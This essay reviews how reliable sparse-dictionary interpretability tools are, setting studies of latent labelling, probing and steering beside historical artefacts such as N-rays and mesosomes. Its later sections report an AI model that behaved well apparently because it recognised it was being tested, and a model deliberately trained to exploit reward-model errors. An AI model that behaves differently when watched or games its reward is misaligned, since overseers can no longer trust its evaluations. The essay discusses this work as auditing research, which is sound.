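Sparse dictionaries were supposed to reduce this problem by separating the meanings that a neuron mixes together, and they probably do. But van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that labelling scores for latents still depend heavily on the texts. They used one automated procedure on four collections: the Pile (a large mixture of text), C4 (text from the web), Wikipedia and computer code. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. It is 1 when every latent keeps its score and about 0 when a latent's score in one condition doesn't help predict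 its score in another. For detection, in which a language model uses the label to pick out the passages that activate the latent, the correlation was 0.15 for dictionaries on a small Pythia model and 0.41 for those on Apertus 8B, a larger model.

Some of this inconsistency is legitimate, since a latent for a programming term should score better on code than on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor consistency between the Pile and C4, which are both broad collections, so specialised latents can't fully explain it. They recommend that researchers report the collection they used and repeat the scoring under other conditions before interpreting a difference between dictionaries.

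### N-rays and the missing prism

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. He detected the rays by eye, in a dark room, where a small spark or a faintly glowing screen seemed to brighten slightly when the rays fell on it. Dozens of other scientists, mostly in France, soon reported seeing the effect, and some found N-rays coming from the human body. Physicists elsewhere tried to reproduce the effect but couldn't see it.

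The change was tiny, and Blondlot's supporters said that observers needed practice and well-rested eyes to see it. This was reasonable, because people do have to learn to see through an unfamiliar instrument. But it also meant that supporters could blame the observer when someone failed to see the rays.

The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in 1904. He asked the observers to say when he was blocking the rays with his hand, and their answers were unrelated to its movements. In another demonstration, an aluminium prism supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum, and the experimenter read off where each part fell. Wood quietly removed the prism in the dark, and the readings stayed the same. He described the visit in a letter to the journal *Nature*, and interest in N-rays outside France soon collapsed.

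Without the observers' knowledge, Wood changed something that had to affect the result if they were right. He didn't need to see N-rays himself or know whether they existed to run this test. A better screen or a brighter spark would not have exposed the error, because the readings came from the observers' expectations.

### Labels written from the best examples

Labelling a latent also involves looking for a pattern and expecting to find one. If a latent is active on 10,000 passages and the labeller, now usually a language model, is given only the 20 that activate it most strongly, the label is based on 0.2% of the passages.

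Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoided written labels because producing one involves choices that could affect the score. Their test presents four passages that activate a latent and one intruder that doesn't, and asks which is the intruder. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents in a small model and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy was 78% when the passages came from the latent's strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of about 0.85 with theirs.

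Paulo and Belrose also ran a version in which all five passages activated the latent, but one did so at a different strength. If a latent meant the same thing at every strength, no one should be able to pick out this intruder more often than by guessing. A Llama model picked it out 51% of the time when the other four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and the intruder came from the weakest. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents are not on-off detectors of a single thing. A label written from the top passages can therefore be accurate for those passages but wrong for much of the latent's activity.

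A label also leads readers to expect a latent to be active on matching text that nobody has checked. Tian and colleagues tested this by giving a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, asking for ten new ones like them, and measuring how often the latent was active on the new passages. They used a dictionary with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B and left out the labels so that a bad label couldn't cause a failure.

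Most latents did well. But of the 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) were active on no more than half of the new passages they should have responded to, and 23 were active on no more than a fifth.

To check whether the language model had written poor imitations, Tian and colleagues showed passages to human readers who didn't know where each one came from. The readers rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. The imitations were evidently good, though the check included only 62 failed passages.

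The 6% is probably too low for the dictionary as a whole. Tian and colleagues studied only about a fifth of the latents they sampled, excluding those that were too rare or were inactive on shortened versions of the latents' own examples. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got larger. Absorption is one likely cause, since a larger dictionary has more specific latents that can activate in place of general ones.

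### How far a labelling score depends on the procedure

Even with a fixed collection of texts, a label's score depends on which examples the program draws. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples from the same collection, the consistency of detection scores was only 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus. Consistency was slightly below zero for simulation, in which a language model uses the label to predict the latent's activity on every token. Changing the wording of the label mattered much less for these two scores, with consistency above 0.8 for both. Fuzzing, in which the language model judges whether marked words activate the latent, had a consistency below 0.3 even when only the wording changed.

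For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, while the type of dictionary accounted for less than 7%. Many papers use these scores to argue that one type of dictionary is better than another. If the papers used different procedures, the differences they report may come from the procedures.

The intraclass correlation can be low even when scores change only slightly, because small random changes will reorder latents that are about equally easy to label. The averages were much steadier than the individual scores, and average detection scores on Pythia ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four collections. An average over hundreds of latents can therefore be useful for comparing two dictionaries, provided the same procedure scores both. A single latent's score is much less useful, and so is a list of the ten best. With a new draw, the top ten by simulation,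 detection or purity (another of the scores) overlapped with the old top ten about as much as chance would predict.

van der Ben and colleagues studied whether scores are consistent, not whether they are right. A perfectly consistent score could still reward a misleading label. This matters for checks that rely on agreement, such as Kim and colleagues' system, which has three language models label each latent and compares the results under three scores. It helps the user decide whether the latent has no coherent pattern or the labels have missed one, perhaps because the shared element is a spelling and not a topic. These faults call for different remedies, since a new label won't fix a bad latent. But the three models may all make the same natural guess, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement may reflect shared biases.

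A closer equivalent of Wood's test would be to replace the passages for some latents with random mixtures, without telling the labeller. If the labeller describes the random mixtures as confidently and specifically as the real sets, the labeller is supplying the pattern.

### Real structures dismissed as artefacts

Reading about mesosomes and N-rays may make someone too ready to reject surprising results. In 1898 the Italian physician Camillo Golgi described a network inside nerve cells that he had stained with silver. The stain was unreliable, the network looked different from one preparation to another, and biologists usually couldn't see it in living cells. For half a century many of them thought the process of preparing the cells produced it. In 1949 George Palade and Albert Claude, both leading cell biologists, argued that the network formed when the chemicals used in that process acted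 on fatty droplets in the cell.

In the mid-1950s electron microscopists, including Albert Dalton and Marie Felix, found a stack of flattened membrane sacs where Golgi had seen his network. This structure, the Golgi apparatus, processes proteins and sorts them for delivery. Palade himself later helped show how newly made proteins pass through it.

Electron micrographs alone could not distinguish the Golgi apparatus from the mesosome, because microscopists used osmium for both. In later tests, biologists found the Golgi apparatus in cells frozen without chemical fixation. They also isolated it and found that it contains particular enzymes. *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a microscopist's memoir, reports that mesosomes had no clear function and were absent from unfixed cells.

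The sceptics had good reasons, most of which would have applied equally well to mesosomes, but they mistakenly treated their suspicion as a finding. If a structure appears only after staining, that is a reason to look for it in some other way, because a stain that reveals a structure and a chemical that creates one can produce the same picture.

Many researchers also regarded dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, as a fault of training. Latents in a dictionary are supposed to be active only rarely, and dense ones are hard to label because their examples seem to have nothing in common. Some researchers changed the training to get rid of them.

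Xiaoqing Sun, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues tested this view in 2025. They took a model's activations, removed all the directions that the dense latents occupied, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. If training produced dense latents regardless of the activations, the new dictionary should have had about as many as the old one. It had hardly any, so the dense latents depended on something in the activations.

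Sun and colleagues also identified functions for some dense latents. Some track a token's position in the text, and others are connected with how certain the model's prediction of the next word is. These properties apply to nearly every token, so latents that represent them should be dense. Readers had been looking for a topic, and position and certainty are hard to recognise from a list of passages.

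The old suspicion was still partly right, because many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's activity can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to describe one quantity that can be positive or negative. Anyone who counts such a pair as two features is counting an artefact of the dictionary. The experiment also shows only that the directions matter as a group, not that the model uses each dense latent as a unit. Sun and colleagues did not find a role for all of them.

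Wrongly rejecting a latent can do lasting harm, because people rarely look again at what they have filtered out. Someone who removes dense latents from every graph will never notice that one of them controls how confident the model is. Microscopists seem to have learned to test their suspicions that a structure is an artefact. When *The Stack* reported an unfamiliar structure in an Antarctic bacterium, it cited mesosomes as an example of what could go wrong, and used several ways of preparing the cells, including freezing, before presenting the structure as new.

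### Warning signs and tests

Each sign below is a reason to run a test, and the result can be evidence for or against the structure.

| Warning sign | Test |
|---|---|
| The same unit turns up in every kind of material | Use a better or different instrument, and try a blank |
| A latent is inactive on an obvious example | Train a classifier for the property, and look for another latent that covers the gap |
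| A latent seems to exist in only one of two models | Measure how much of the other model's activity its direction can account for |
| A structure appears only after one step of preparation | Leave out that step, using a method known to show similar structures |
| A label comes from one collection or only the strongest examples | Label again with other texts and weaker activations, and try new text that fits the label |
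| Only people who know the expected answer can see the effect | Change the conditions without telling them |
| A latent looks like a fault of training | Remove its direction from the activations, retrain, and see whether similar latents return |

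## Deciding what a tool can be relied on for

Running every test on every latent would take too long, and a tool with known faults can still be good enough for some jobs. Lindsey and colleagues judge their tool as they would a microscope, by the discoveries it makes possible, so they regard case studies as the best test of its value.

The microscope did well by this standard, partly because people could confirm some of its discoveries without one. Semmelweis's hand-washing, for example, saved lives whether or not anyone had looked at the bacteria. A discovery that people can check only with the tool that produced it is weak evidence for the tool. Mesosomes would have counted as a success for the electron microscope for more than a decade, until they were found to be artefacts of how the bacteria were prepared.

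The finding that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts has the same weakness, because people can be satisfied with an explanation that hasn't been confirmed. The Boston microscopist who reported seeing Nobert's finest lines was also satisfied with the observation. The figure would be more informative alongside the share of graphs that readers find satisfying when the labels are shuffled.

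Even taken at face value, the figure is good for some purposes and bad for others. If a graph takes up to two hours to read, finding a satisfying one takes about a day's work, which is reasonable for someone exploring a model. But someone who needs to know why a model gave one particular answer can't switch to an easier prompt.

The finding about rhyming couplets is one of the better discoveries by this stricter standard. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku improvises its rhymes, but instead found latents for "rabbit" and "habit" active before the second line began. When they suppressed the "rabbit" plan, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They used the dictionary to make the edit, but anyone can see its effect by reading the new line.

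### The evidence each job needs

| Job | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | A later test that doesn't depend on the tool, and a count of the suggestions that failed |
| Measuring how much of something is present | Error rates on labelled examples like the ones to be measured |
| Changing what a model does | A comparison with prompting and further training |
| Certifying that something is absent | The rate at which the same procedure finds it when it is there |

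A tool that suggests hypotheses can be wrong often, if its hypotheses are easy to test. A tool used for measurement has less room for error. Suppose a latent for fraud is active on 3% of a company's conversations. If it activates on half of the real cases and 1% of the other conversations, the true rate of fraud is about 4%. If its false-alarm rate is 2.5% instead of 1%, the true rate is only about 1%. A user who hasn't measured the false-alarm rate therefore can't tell how much fraud there is.

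Tools are hardest to rely on for showing that something is absent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a search would detect an existing objective 40% of the time and never report a false one. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 6%. With a 95% detection rate, it would fall to about 0.6%. For a real model, nobody knows whether the detection rate is closer to 40% or 95%.

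The missing number can't be worked out from explained variance, because a very rare behaviour hardly affects that measure and could lie entirely in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They say that the transcoder may have missed the plans in the rest, or that the model may not always plan. They can't determine which from the graphs alone.

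### Dictionaries against simpler methods

If dictionaries find the concepts that a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this with probes on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or a headline came from a front page. They trained ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token, and dictionary probes on the 16 or 128 latents whose activity differed most between the two answers.

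They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. To imitate choosing a method in practice, they picked the best method for each question on one set of examples and measured it on another, first with the dictionary probes available and then without. With plenty of data, they chose a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 questions when those probes were available, and average performance was slightly lower than without them.

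Kantamneni and colleagues expected dictionaries to help more in difficult conditions, because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the data. But the dictionaries had no meaningful advantage on average when there were as few as two training examples, when the classes were very uneven, or when up to half the training labels were flipped. They also tested probes on text that differed from the training text. One latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after they translated the prompts into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all, which a reader could not have known from the latent's label.

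An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for dictionary probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to explain why their results differed. When the probes used only the last token, dictionary probes won on 2.2% of questions. Their win rate rose to 19.6% when they could use every token, as in Anthropic's study, but fell to 8.7% against a good ordinary probe that also used every token. The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a recurring pattern in the project, with promising results disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

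Steering gave worse results. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to make two Gemma models include a given concept in their answers, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a fluent, relevant answer that omits the concept scores 0. Asking for the concept in a prompt averaged 0.894. LoRA, a form of further training that needs little compute, averaged 0.615, and dictionary latents averaged 0.165.

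The dictionaries' automatic labels were part of the problem, even though the concepts were taken from those labels. When Wu and colleagues used latents chosen by label to detect concepts, the average AUC was 0.695. When they instead chose latents by their performance on labelled examples, it rose to 0.917, not far below the best method's 0.942, so the dictionaries contained much better detectors than those chosen by label. But the newly chosen latents were slightly worse at steering, scoring 0.157, so a latent that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily produce it well.

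In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether whole dictionaries that are more interpretable are also better for steering. They trained 90 dictionaries, covering three language models, five types of dictionary and six levels of sparsity, and compared their automated interpretability scores with their steering scores. The rank correlation was about 0.30, which means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen dictionaries steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. They then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. These steered much better, but the correlation with interpretability disappeared. Someone who wants to control a model should therefore choose latents by their effects rather than by how clear their labels are.

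Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report a more favorable result for dictionaries in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their own posts. A latent that is active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" gets that label. They kept the 50 best matches from each site, and on several sites, steering with these latents worked about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. Prompting was still better overall.

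The match with LoRA is less impressive than it sounds because the LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts. The new concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Selecting the best 50 matches also favours concepts that the dictionary represents well. The comparison with prompting is fairer because both methods used the same concepts and instructions. In that comparison, the gap in how well answers included the concept mostly closed. Jørgensen and Hansen take this as good evidence that their labels are right, but they still call steering with latents a form of "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for products.

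### Harmful requests, and an argument about what the test showed

In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders. They reported a test with an obvious practical use, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with new jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). Dictionary probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which worked very well and needed little compute.

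In the discussion of the post, Samuel Marks, who led Anthropic's work on the model with a planted objective, objected that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better probes. He argued that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and they might not, even if the dictionary had found every concept correctly. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team replied that this experiment was only one of his reasons. Several other practical tests had failed, dictionaries had shown faults such as absorption, and he thought it shouldn't have been so hard to find uses for them if they were as good as people had hoped. He also thought the gap was too large to dismiss, because a dictionary that contained the right concept should at least have come close.

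Another reader suggested that the dictionary might have found the model's own notion of harm, which could differ slightly from the one in the test data. A probe trained on the test's labels would then score higher, even though the latent described the model better. The reader proposed comparing how well each method predicts whether the model will refuse a request, which would be a fairer test of whether the dictionary describes the model. But for a company that just wants to catch harmful prompts, the original test was the right one, and the company should use the ordinary probe.

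### Finding what nobody thought to look for

In all these tests, the researchers named the concept first. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this explains the poor results. In probing and steering, a concept is an input to the method. When someone asks which concepts a model uses to do addition, the concept is the output, and a probe can't help because nobody knows what to train it on. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer, even if it is familiar once found. They add that a dictionary is at a disadvantage in detecting known concepts because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activations.

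The distinction is sound and fits Haiku's rhymes well, but it shows only that probes are the wrong comparison, not that dictionaries are better at discovery than other methods. Two cases from Kantamneni and colleagues give mixed evidence. In the first, a latent's activity seemed to conflict with a standard dataset's labels for which sentences were grammatical, and where they conflicted, the label was often wrong. A vote by three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from a quarter of the labels. In the second, a latent separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, but it was mostly active on punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

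The researchers had not suspected either fault before noticing it through latents, which supports Peng and colleagues. They later found that looking at the text on which an ordinary probe was most active would have revealed the same faults. Marks mentions a similar disappointment with his own auditing game, where searching the training data by meaning worked well. Another participant in the discussion thought dictionaries could still help generate hypotheses, but found it unclear whether they were better than methods that need no access to the model's internals and no expensive training.

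Rajiv Movva, Kenny Peng and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They trained dictionaries on representations of texts such as news headlines and looked for latents that predicted an outcome, like the number of clicks. They reported that this produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as competing methods. Each hypothesis was a plain description, such as whether a headline mentions protest, so they could test it on new headlines without using the dictionary.

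Marks thinks only about a third of the value of interpretability lies in finding problems nobody anticipated. He is more interested in problems that people know about but can't isolate with data. For example, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender. His group removed latents related to gender without using labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words later proved to work well too. He concedes that the task was easier than he had thought, but still expects harder cases where deleting words won't be enough.

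### Audits before release

A company checking a new model has to do several of these jobs at once. It wants to find unexpected problems and to be able to say that serious ones are absent.

Anthropic used interpretability tools in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025. During safety tests, the model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on recognising this. Researchers compared the model at different stages of training and found that latents related to fake or suspicious content had become more active. When they suppressed representations of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

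This is a good use of the tools, because the latents suggested a specific worry and the researchers then examined the model's behaviour. The last result still depends on a comparison with control edits of similar size. The case also shows why an audit of this kind can't serve as a certificate. The audit gave Anthropic a reason to trust its behavioural tests less, but finding nothing in the latents would not have been a strong reason to trust those tests more.

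Lindsey and colleagues had a better-controlled case in the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit errors in reward models. One latent represented those errors. It was active on all 100 short questions they tried when they presented each as a dialogue with an assistant, but on only one when they presented the questions alone. Suppressing this and related latents cut the chance of one planted habit, adding an unrequested verse about the poem, from about 48% to 12%. They hadn't expected the latent to be active in every dialogue, but they already knew the model's objective, so the case is better evidence of how well the tool can explain a known problem than of how often it would find a hidden one.

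### The model as the microscope

In another version of the microscope comparison, the trained model is the instrument and the world is the specimen. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described an idea of Chris Olah's called "microscope AI". People would train a powerful model to make predictions but would not let it act. They would look inside it to find what it had learned about the world, then use that knowledge themselves. The attraction is that they would get much of the benefit of a very capable system without having to trust its decisions.

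A biologist who finds a new trait with the help of a latent can check the animals for it. If the trait is there, it doesn't matter much whether the latent is a real unit of the model or an artefact of the dictionary. But even a perfect description of the model doesn't establish a claim about the world, because the model may have learned something false. The latent for punctuation reflected a real pattern in the dataset, but that pattern doesn't show that people like to end their writing with a space.

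The best-known example comes from chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became stronger than any human by playing against itself. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its activations for concepts, in the form of directions that distinguished the lines of play it chose from worse ones it had considered. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) calls such concepts "dynamical" because they involve a sequence of positions. Schut and colleagues kept the concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and that another network could learn from examples.

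They then showed the examples to four leading grandmasters. The players first tried some positions without help, then saw AlphaZero's moves for positions with the same concepts, and finally tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. They didn't need to see a direction or a label, so their improvement is a confirmation from outside the tool. But four players is very few, and the correct answer was whatever AlphaZero would play, so practice with AlphaZero's style could explain some of the improvement. A stronger test would give other players the same amount of practice on AlphaZero positions chosen without regard to the concepts.

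*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) started with things biologists already knew. The researchers trained dictionaries on the activations of a general vision model, without using labels for what the pictures contained. On ordinary scenes, 26% of the object classes had a latent that matched them reasonably well, compared with 8% for the best older method the researchers tried. On photographs of fish, some latents picked out parts such as the head and the dorsal fin, and the researchers checked these against existing annotations.

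Their last test used *Heliconius* butterflies, in which different subspecies have evolved to look alike. They ranked latents by how well each one separated two subspecies, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation). For example, if you pair each butterfly of one subspecies with each of the other, and a latent is more active on the first subspecies in 90% of the pairs, its score is 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8. The highest-ranked latents included ones for wing markings that experts already use to tell the subspecies apart, although the researchers had supplied only the subspecies' names.

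Beattie and colleagues describe this as a first step and leave the discovery of unknown traits for future work. Their caution is sensible, because rediscovering known traits shows that the method can put real traits near the top of a list, but it doesn't show how many of the other entries are real. A biologist could test this by taking the top 20 latents that match no known trait, writing down the trait each seems to mark, and asking colleagues who haven't seen the list to look for those traits on new specimens.
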